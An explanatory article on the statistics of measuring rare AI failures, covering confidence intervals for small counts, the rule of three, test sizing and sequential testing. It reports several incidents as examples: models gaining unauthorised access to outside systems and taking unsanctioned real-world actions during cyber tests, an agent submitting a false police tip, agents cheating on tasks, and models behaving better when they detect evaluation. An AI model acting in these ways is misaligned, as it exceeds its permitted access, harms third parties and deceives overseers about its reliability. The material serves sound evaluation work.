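# Statistical conclusion validity in evaluations of rare AI failures: confidence intervals, multiple testing and pre-registration

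## What is statistical conclusion validity, and why do rare failures strain it?

Statistical conclusion validity is the degree to which data justify a statistical claim. Developers and outside testers make such claims about an AI system after running it many times and counting how often it does something it should not. They might claim that it fails in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, or that a new version fails less often than the old one. Some of the worst failures are rare, which makes these claims hard to justify because a test may contain only a few failures or none.

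Suppose a company wants an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text) to handle its payments, but worries that the agent will pay an unauthorised account. Before the company deploys the agent, testers try 1,000 times to trick it into making such a payment. The number of independent attempts, n, is 1,000, and the event count, k, is the number of those attempts that end in an unauthorised payment. The company wants to know the failure rate, p, which is the true probability that one attempt, drawn in the way the testers drew theirs, ends in that failure. Nobody can observe p, so the testers have to estimate it from k and n.

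### Four kinds of validity

The term comes from Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, who in a 1979 book expanded Campbell's older distinction between internal and external validity into four kinds of validity. They used "statistical conclusion validity" to refer to the proper use of statistics to infer whether a presumed cause and effect vary together. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter in the book's successor (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), kept that definition and gave more weight to the size of the effect. That emphasis matters for AI testing, where many evaluations estimate a rate without making a comparison.

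Internal validity is about whether one thing caused another. If the agent fails less often after the company installs a filter, the filter may be the reason, or the vendor may have updated the model in the same week. Construct validity is about whether a measure represents what it is meant to, such as whether a wrong payment in a simulated ledger is a fair stand-in for the fraud the company fears. External validity is about whether the result holds for other attackers, other firms and later versions of the agent.

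Good statistics cannot fix problems with the other three types of validity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and found that 68% relied on isolated single exchanges with a model. People use AI in safety-critical settings over many steps, so measuring the failure rate for single exchanges more precisely does not make the test more representative of that use.

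Shadish and colleagues also insist that "validity is a property of inferences" and that no design or method has it by itself. This matters for rare failures because the same data can support one conclusion about a failure rate but not another. If the payment agent doesn't fail in any of the 1,000 attempts, the testers have strong evidence that its failure rate under attack is below 1%, but almost none that it is below one in a million.

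### Null hypotheses, errors and intervals

Suppose the company will accept the agent only if its failure rate under attack is below 1%. The testers start by assuming that the rate is exactly 1%, which is too high to accept, and check whether the data would be unlikely if that were true. Statisticians call this assumption a null hypothesis. At a rate of 1%, a test of 1,000 attempts produces ten failures on average, but the number varies by chance, so one test might produce seven and the next thirteen.

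The testers count three failures. If the true rate were 1%, about one test in a hundred would produce three or fewer. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so here it is about 0.01. (The "p" is unrelated to the failure rate p.) Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this test means a count of four or fewer. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true.

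The testers can make two kinds of error. If the true rate is 1% and the agent happens to fail four times or fewer, they will wrongly declare it better than the limit. This is a type I error, or false positive, and it happens in about 3% of such tests. If the agent really is better than the limit but fails five times or more, they will miss the difference, which is a type II error. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if it exists. With 1,000 attempts, this test has a power of more than 99% if the agent's true rate is 0.1%, but only 44% if the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit.

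A confidence interval gives more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. It is a range computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Three failures in 1,000 attempts give an estimated rate of 0.3% and a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.87%. Even with 1,000 attempts, the top of that range is about fourteen times the bottom. The discussion of small counts covers the formulas and how to choose among them.

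Sound statistical methods still produce some errors. García-Pérez (2012), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, quotes the remark that "it is a statistician's duty to be wrong the stated number of times". A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive will sometimes report one without having done anything improper. Problems arise when the real risk differs from the stated one, or when the analysis could not have answered the question.

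### The classic threats, as they appear in AI testing

Of the threats to statistical conclusion validity, rarity worsens low power most directly. The relative precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed. A thousand attempts would yield about 500 failures from a system that fails half the time, which is plenty, but only about one from an agent that fails once in a thousand attempts.

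Cook and Campbell had good reason to count low power among their concerns about statistical conclusion validity. Readers of a safety evaluation easily take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference", and that inference is unsafe when the study has low power. García-Pérez would instead treat low power as a design fault, separate from statistical conclusion validity, because a conclusion is valid on this view if it is wrong with the stated probabilities, even when power is low. This view is partly right, since testers who find no failures and claim only a loose upper limit on the failure rate have made no mistake.

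Violated assumptions are harder to spot, because the formulas still produce a result. The usual formulas assume that attempts are independent. Testers who produce 1,000 attempts by rewording twenty templates have far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts, because an agent that resists one wording will probably resist its near-copies. Many standard tests also assume that the researchers fixed the number of attempts before they began. A team that checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look favourable changes the risk of a false positive, often without knowing by how much. García-Pérez cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which between 20% and 60% admitted to practices of this sort. AI testers may be at least as tempted, because they can add another batch of attempts overnight, while recruiting more human subjects takes weeks.

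Running many analyses and treating each as though it stood alone also makes a researcher more likely to see a relationship where none exists. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* calls this "fishing". An AI laboratory can compare several models on dozens of benchmarks, then remove components one at a time to see what each contributes. That adds up to hundreds of tests, and some will come out positive by chance.

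Measurement can be unreliable because scores vary and because graders make mistakes. A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt ended in failure. Yu and colleagues note that scores often vary with the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the phrasing of the prompt and the version of the grader. The payment agent's failures are easy to grade because the money either reached the wrong account or did not, whereas deciding whether a written answer was harmful takes judgement. A grader that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 200 as a failure will produce about five false alarms in 1,000 attempts, more than the three real failures in the example. When the count is three, even one wrong mark changes the estimated rate by a third.

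Current benchmarks give readers little help in judging any of this. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or only on the share of passes and failures, typically reported as a single number with no confidence interval. Nearly all of them (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. One benchmark that the review examines closely, AIR 2024, draws its risk categories from government regulations and company policies and checks its automated grader against human judgement, but it reports a refusal rate of 89% without a confidence interval.

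### Why scale makes rare failures matter

A failure rate of one in a million can still produce many failures when a system is widely used. Suppose a vendor sells the payment agent to 10,000 firms and each uses it to make 100,000 payments a year, or a billion payments in all. If one payment in a million goes to an unauthorised account, about 1,000 payments are misdirected every year.

If an auditor checks 1,000 of those payments at random, the expected number of failures in the sample is 0.001, and 999 out of 1,000 such audits would find none. An audit of a perfect agent would also find none, so a clean result barely distinguishes an agent that loses 1,000 payments a year from one that loses none. A hypothesis test has the same limitation. If the null hypothesis is a failure rate of one in a million, even the best possible result, zero failures, has a p-value of 0.999, so this audit could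 not show that the agent's failure rate is lower than that.

The audit samples ordinary payments, whereas the company's 1,000 attempts are all attacks, so the two failure rates can differ greatly. If the agent fails in 0.3% of attacks, never fails otherwise, and attackers target one payment in 3,000, it fails on one payment in a million. A test made up of attacks can therefore find failures that a random audit would almost certainly miss, but using its result to forecast failures in real use requires an estimate of how often attacks occur. That estimate can affect the forecast more than the test score does. When Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with figures for how common the risk is in real use, systems with similar scores differed by a factor of about ten in the risk they implied.

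### Incidents without a denominator

Most people hear of rare AI failures through single incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes several of the company's own. One category is the submission of a sensitive form on a real website, and one such form was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026 it filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a murder. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them in October, and found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

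The incident proves that the failure can happen, but we can't estimate its rate without a denominator, and Fortune doesn't report the number of runs. One false tip in 100 runs would suggest a rate near 1%, and one in ten million runs would suggest a rate 100,000 times lower. Even if we knew the number of runs, we would have to choose between the rate per run and the rate per visit to a page with a police form, which differ because most webpages have no such form. The numerator is also uncertain, because a count of known incidents leaves out the ones nobody has noticed, and the police didn't know about this tip for more than eleven weeks.

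The choice of denominator can affect an estimated failure rate more than any other factor. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts from work unrelated to cybersecurity, where this failure had little opportunity to occur.

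The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Having both counts lets us calculate a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. This rate is for one model with internet access open and the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it would be a mistake to apply it to ordinary use.

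## What does a count of zero or a few failures say about the true rate?

Suppose the payment agent resists all 1,000 attacks. Its estimated failure rate is zero, but an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through about 60% of such tests without a failure. Zero failures therefore can't show that the agent never fails, but they can rule out failure rates so high that 1,000 attacks without a failure would have been very unlikely.

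### The rule of three

If the agent fails each attempt with probability p, it resists each one with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, it resists all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 attempts, this probability is 37% at a failure rate of 0.1% and about 0.004% at a rate of 1%. The testers look for the rate that brings it down to exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 0.299% when n is 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure.

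When p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p for small p, so np is about 3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule slightly overstates the bound. After ten attempts with no failures it gives 30%, where the exact figure is 26%, but by 1,000 attempts there is almost no difference.

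Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact bound to sets of prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited AdvBench benchmark, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%, or one in 701.

Some reports give 3.7/n for the same result because they use a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance that the whole interval lies below the true rate and a 2.5% chance that it lies above. The upper end then solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, and since ln 0.025 is −3.69, it is about 3.7/n, or 0.37% for the payment agent. With no failures, the interval starts at zero and can't lie above the true rate, so only the first kind of error is possible and the real confidence is 97.5%. Testers who only want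 to claim that a rate is low can use the one-sided bound, as long as they chose it beforehand and label it as one-sided.

Either bound is the highest rate that the test leaves standing, and neither is an estimate of the rate itself.

### Why the usual interval shrinks to nothing

Most published error bars for AI tests use a different formula, r ± 1.96 standard errors, where r = k/n is the estimated rate and the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. About 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

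With no failures, the estimated rate r is zero and so is the standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the confidence interval then has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. The interval is the same after 10 attempts without a failure as after 1,000. This happens because the formula uses the estimated rate to calculate how much the count would vary from test to test, and if the true rate were zero, the count would never vary.

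The normal interval is still unreliable when there is one failure. For one failure in 1,000 attempts, it runs from below zero, which is impossible for a rate, to 0.30%. That upper end is lower than the 0.37% that the two-sided calculation gives for no failures, so finding a failure would appear to make the agent safer. With 1,000 attempts, the lower end is also below zero for two or three failures.

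The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. A computer draws many new samples from the observed results, putting each result back after drawing it, and takes the spread of the resampled rates as the interval. If none of the 1,000 results is a failure, no new sample contains a failure, and the interval again runs from zero to zero. If one result is a failure, few of the new samples contain more than three copies of it, so the interval stops at about 0.3%.

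### Intervals that work for small counts

Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 for calculating a confidence interval without the normal approximation. The interval is called "exact" because it uses the true probabilities of each count. For three failures in 1,000 attempts, testers find the upper end by raising the candidate failure rate until the probability of three or fewer failures drops to 2.5%. This happens at 0.87%, a rate that would produce nearly nine failures on average. They find the lower end by reducing the candidate rate until the probability of three or more failures drops to 2.5%, which happens at 0.06%. When there are no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is the zero-failure bound.

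Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but repairs its weak point. Wilson computed the standard error from the candidate rate p instead of the estimated rate. The interval keeps every p that satisfies

|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. The midpoint is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is roughly the failure rate the testers would get if they added two failures and two successes to their results. The interval therefore has some width even when k is zero, with an upper end of 3.84/(n + 3.84).

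A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The usual prior is uniform, meaning that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After k failures in n attempts, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, this particular interval contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right.

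The uniform prior is pessimistic for a payment agent, since it implies a 99% chance that the agent fails more than one attack in a hundred. Testers could lower the bound with a more favourable prior, but readers would have to accept that prior to accept the result. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the error bars depend only on the benchmark results.

The table compares the methods for the payment agent after 1,000 attempts. All the intervals are two-sided and use a 95% level.

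| Method | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | below 0 to 0.30% | below 0 to 0.64% |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.3% | 0 to 0.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Beta posterior | 0.003% to 0.37% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.11% to 0.87% |

When there are no failures, the Beta interval starts just above zero only because the calculation always cuts some probability from the bottom. A test with no failures gives no evidence against a rate of zero, so it makes more sense to cut the whole 5% from the top. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is what the exact method would give after one more attempt without a failure.

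### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods by simulation, because coverage is easy to measure when the true rate is known. They drew 100 true success rates, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 in total. They repeated this five times with new random numbers. For each evaluation they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and they counted how many intervals contained the true rate.

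The normal and bootstrap intervals missed the true rate too often, especially in small tests. Even with 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level at every test size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than the stated level.

These results understate the danger for rare failures, because only about one in a hundred of the simulated systems failed less than 1% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues warn about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but they deliberately name no cut-off, saying it would depend on the context. For a rare failure, even 1,000 attempts can be far too few for the normal formula. If the payment agent's true rate is 0.1%, 37% of such tests will contain no failures. The formula will then give a zero-width interval that misses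 the true rate, so its coverage is only about 63%.

At the same true rate of 0.1%, the Wilson and Beta intervals have about 92% coverage, and Clopper-Pearson has about 98%. The first two miss the true rate when the test produces three or more failures, because their lower limits are then above 0.1%. Clopper-Pearson misses it only when there are four or more. None of the three can have exactly 95% coverage here, because the number of failures is always a whole number.

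### Is the exact interval too cautious?

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and describe Clopper-Pearson as "overly conservative (too wide) in practice". Kaur, by contrast, wants every report of a clean red-team test to include the exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound. (A red team attacks a system in order to find its failures.)

The best choice of interval depends partly on its use. Wilson and Beta intervals have good coverage on average across many possible true rates, which suits a researcher putting error bars on dozens of benchmark scores. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. That guarantee is more useful than good average coverage to a company deciding whether to release one agent, because the agent has a single true rate and the company doesn't know what it is.

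An interval that is wider than necessary can hide a real difference or make a developer run more attempts than the claim needs. But for small counts, nearly all the extra width of the Clopper-Pearson interval is at the lower end. A safety claim depends on the upper end, and after three failures in 1,000 attempts the upper ends of the three intervals are 0.87%, 0.88% and 0.87%. The lower end matters to someone arguing that the failure rate is at least some value.

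The choice of method matters more for a one-sided bound after a test with no failures. Wilson's method gives about 2.7/n, or 0.27% for 1,000 attempts, compared with 0.30% for the exact method. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.28% would have no failures in about 6% of such tests, so Wilson's bound would be too low more often than the 5% a 95% bound allows. The exact bound keeps this error rate to at most 5% and takes one line to compute, so it is the better choice for claiming that a failure is rare. The one-sided Beta bound is almost identical to the exact bound.

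### Precision comes from failures, not attempts

When failures are rare, the probability of seeing a given number of them depends almost entirely on the expected count, np. A thousand attempts at a failure rate of 0.1% and 10,000 attempts at 0.01% both produce one failure on average, and the chances of seeing none, one or two are nearly the same in each. If the expected count is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly j failures as approximately e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!. Testers can therefore use the Clopper-Pearson steps to calculate limits on λ once for each observed count, then divide those limits by n to get limits on the failure rate.

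For the payment agent, n is 1,000:

| Failures (k) | Estimated rate | 95% limits on the expected count | 95% interval for the failure rate | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 3.69 | 0% to 0.37% | – |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 220 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.06% to 0.88% | 14 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.80 to 18.39 | 0.48% to 1.84% | 3.8 |

The Poisson limits are approximate and give a very slightly wider interval than the exact method. After three failures, the upper limit is 0.88% instead of 0.87%.

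After zero, one or three failures, the whole confidence interval lies below the company's limit of 1%. After ten failures, it runs from about half the limit to almost twice the limit, so we can't tell from the test whether the true rate is above or below 1%. Ten failures still give a much more precise estimate, in relative terms, than one failure, which is consistent with rates as different as one in 200 and one in 30,000.

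More attempts improve relative precision only if they produce more failures. Suppose testers make 100,000 attempts on a much safer agent and again count three failures. The interval is now 0.0006% to 0.0088%, a hundred times lower than before, but the upper end is still 14 times the lower end. For a rare failure, the standard error divided by the estimated rate is approximately 1/√k, where k is the number of failures, whatever the number of attempts. This ratio is about 32% with ten failures and 10% with 100, and halving it takes four times as many failures.

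When there are no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate at a given confidence level depends only on the number of attempts, n, and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to it. Testers use this relationship to plan how many attempts to make.

### What a bare percentage hides

A reported failure rate of 0.3% could come from tests of very different sizes. One failure in 333 attempts gives an exact 95% interval from about 0.008% to 1.7%, while 30 failures in 10,000 attempts give an interval from 0.20% to 0.43%. The company could accept the agent based on the larger test but not the smaller one, and it can't tell from the rate alone which test the developer ran.

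A reported rate of 0% is even harder to interpret. The one-sided upper bound is 5.8% after 50 attempts with no failures, but 0.006% after 50,000. Rounding can also hide failures, since four failures in 10,000 attempts appear as "0.0%" to one decimal place. Publishing the number of attempts doesn't fully solve this, because a reported rate of 0.3% over 10,000 attempts could mean anything from 25 to 34 failures.

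In a review published in July 2026, Kaur examined nine public safety disclosures from developers of leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and attempts. None of the documents reported how strongly the attempts depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and nine documents are too few to establish how common such omissions are across the industry, but the omissions do occur in the documents that regulators and customers are most likely to read.

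The exception is in the model card, or technical summary, for Anthropic's Claude 2. Evaluators judged the responses to four of 328 prompts that Anthropic had kept out of training to be more harmful than a standard refusal. With both numbers available, Kaur calculates an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but its count of four refers to prompts. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, those four prompts produced between four and 20 harmful responses. The rate per response could then be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, before allowing for chance. Users receive responses, so this rate matters more to them. Kaur therefore proposes a reporting template in which k is an exact whole number in the same unit as n, with the number of responses per prompt stated separately. Developers already have these figures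 when they finish a test.

Other testers have published the counts needed to calculate a rate and its interval. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). These counts give a rate of 14.1% and, if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 18%.

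### The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark in the tracker measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and its GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

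Calculating a confidence interval for the 0.8% cheating rate requires the number of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but doesn't give the number of variants. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and one cheat in 125 runs is exactly 0.8%. The exact interval would run from 0.02% to 4.4%.

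The design can't have been just 125 equally weighted runs, however, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%, and Sol's is 1.1%. If Astra instead cheated in eight of 1,000 independent runs, its score would still be 0.8%, but the interval would be 0.35% to 1.6%. The upper end for one cheating run in 125 is nearly three times as high.

The total number of runs still wouldn't be enough to calculate a sound interval, because the score is an average of 25 separate rates. An agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. Only the first has a specific weakness that its developer could look for. Five runs of one scenario are also unlikely to be independent, so a sound interval needs the count for each scenario. Readers can look for those counts in the full data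 for each model and environment, which Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes.

Gray Swan calculates its own intervals. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, but doesn't name the method or the confidence level. If it is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as the exact interval for seven failures in 170 independent attempts, which runs from 1.7% to 8.3%. A range that wide still clearly separates Opus 5.5 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%, but it gives much less reason to trust the order of models whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

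Gray Swan reports both the counts and the percentage for a public competition in November 2026 in which people tried to break models' safeguards: 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. If the attempts were independent, the uncertainty from chance would be only about 0.014 percentage points either way, less than the uncertainty from rounding the denominator to 5.7 million. But the attempts were probably not independent, because each one was a single message and many of the 4,508 participants presumably sent message after message in pursuit of the same break.

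## How many attempts does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Testers can also use the rule of three to plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit p0, they need about 3/p0 attempts with no failures. That is 299 attempts for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about three million for one in a million.

Requiring zero failures keeps the test short, but it can reject good systems. Suppose the payment agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the company's limit. In 299 attempts it fails 0.3 times on average, so the chance that it fails at least once and is rejected is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

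Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and making more attempts. If they allow c failures, they need enough attempts that an agent exactly at the limit would produce c or fewer only 5% of the time. In the Poisson approximation this takes λ/p0 attempts, where λ solves

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^c/c!) = 0.05

| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Attempts for a limit of 1% | Chance that an agent at a tenth of the limit fails the test | Chance that an agent at half the limit fails the test |
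|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p0 | 299 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 4.7/p0 | 473 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 6.3/p0 | 628 | 3% | 61% |
| 12 | 19.4/p0 | 1,941 | almost 0 | 18% |

An agent whose failure rate is half the limit needs a far longer test than one whose rate is a tenth of it. The company therefore has to estimate the agent's failure rate before it can choose a test plan.

Testers also have to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose they plan 299 attempts, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 because the table permits one failure there. An agent exactly at the limit then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the testers are willing to extend again to 628 after a second failure, the agent passes 9.3% of the time.

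### How far a clean result should move belief

A 95% rule tells the company when to accept a result, but not how much the result should change its mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. For n attempts with no failures, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is the elevated failure rate and p_s is the acceptable one, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

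If a test of 520 attempts produces no failures, and failure rates of 1% and 0.5% were considered equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio Λ of the higher rate to the lower is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%.

Kaur calls the largest shift that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget its "evidential ceiling". For a claim of safety, a clean result sets the ceiling, because no other outcome of the test favours the lower rate more strongly. To bring Λ down to a target τ, testers need about −ln τ / (p_u(1 − r)) clean attempts, where r is p_s/p_u. Turning the formula round gives the lowest failure rate at which the largest affordable test, of N attempts, can still reach the target:

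p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 attempts, a halved failure rate and a target of only halving the odds, p_min is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for failures rarer than this and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The target should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the risk is elevated, those odds must fall to 1:100 before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean attempts when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

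Kaur assumes that testers can afford 100,000 attempts, but some tests are already much larger. Gray Swan's November competition drew 5.7 million attempts, which would move the boundary to about one in four million if they were independent. The boundary depends on cost and will move as automated testing gets cheaper, but a failure ten times rarer will still take ten times as many attempts.

Kaur also compares a clean result in 520 attempts with a single failure. If the two candidate rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, one failure almost doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, Kaur finds that the clean result is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4. But in that case both results favour the lower rate, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 attempts. The comparison therefore does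 not show that a clean test can cancel out a failure that somebody has reproduced.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a system with an unacceptable failure rate. Its probability is (1 − p)^n:

| True failure rate | 250 attempts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
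| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight evaluation suites in Kaur's audit range from 250 prompts (XSTest) to 2,100 (SafetyBench). Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed when the rate is 0.1%. At a rate of one in 100,000, a suite would need about 300,000 prompts, more than 140 times as many as the largest suite has. Kaur also found that none of the eight would reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which is harder than bounding a single rate.

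In the audit's calculation, the suites differ only in size. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score on either would not be a count of zero harmful answers. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the comparison, arguing that developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

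Kaur had to assume the failure rates too, because published estimates for leading models are sparse, so we can't tell from the audit which real categories of harm current benchmarks can't assess. The sample sizes are more reliable, because a company can treat the rate in each row as a limit it has chosen, without guessing how often its system fails.

The independence assumption is more likely to fail. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. Under a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, a system that fails 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of showing no failures. With independent prompts, the chance was 0.5%, so even this modest correlation makes the suite miss the 5% standard.

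### Could the test have found the failure?

A clean result is also weak evidence if the test would have missed the failure. Laboratory scientists guard against this with a positive control, a sample known to contain what they are looking for. Kaur wants AI testers to do the same by running their procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and reporting how often the procedure detects it. For the payment agent, the control might be a version the testers deliberately left unprotected.

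Kaur illustrates the point with expert campaigns, in which a tester adapts each message to the last reply. Because the messages depend on one another, the whole campaign counts as one attempt. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together would provide less evidence than that single one.

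These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. A reference model may be easier to break than the model under test, especially if the tested model behaves better when it detects an evaluation. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to measure, because testers would need models already known to be acceptable. Still, a failed control is easy to interpret. If the testers can't make the unprotected agent misdirect a payment, their failure to make the protected agent do so is very weak evidence that it is safe.

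### Stopping early without cheating

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability have the same structure as claims that a failure is rare. In the 2026 conference paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a one-sided test of whether the model succeeds at the dangerous task less often than a stated threshold. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small for the thresholds their policy claims implied. They also derived a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent.

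Their method builds on the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Testers update a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop when it reaches an upper or lower threshold. Suppose they want to know whether the payment agent's failure rate is 0.1% or 1%. The ratio starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, each time the agent resists, and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, each time the agent fails. They accept the agent when the ratio reaches 20 and reject it when the ratio falls to 0.1 or below.

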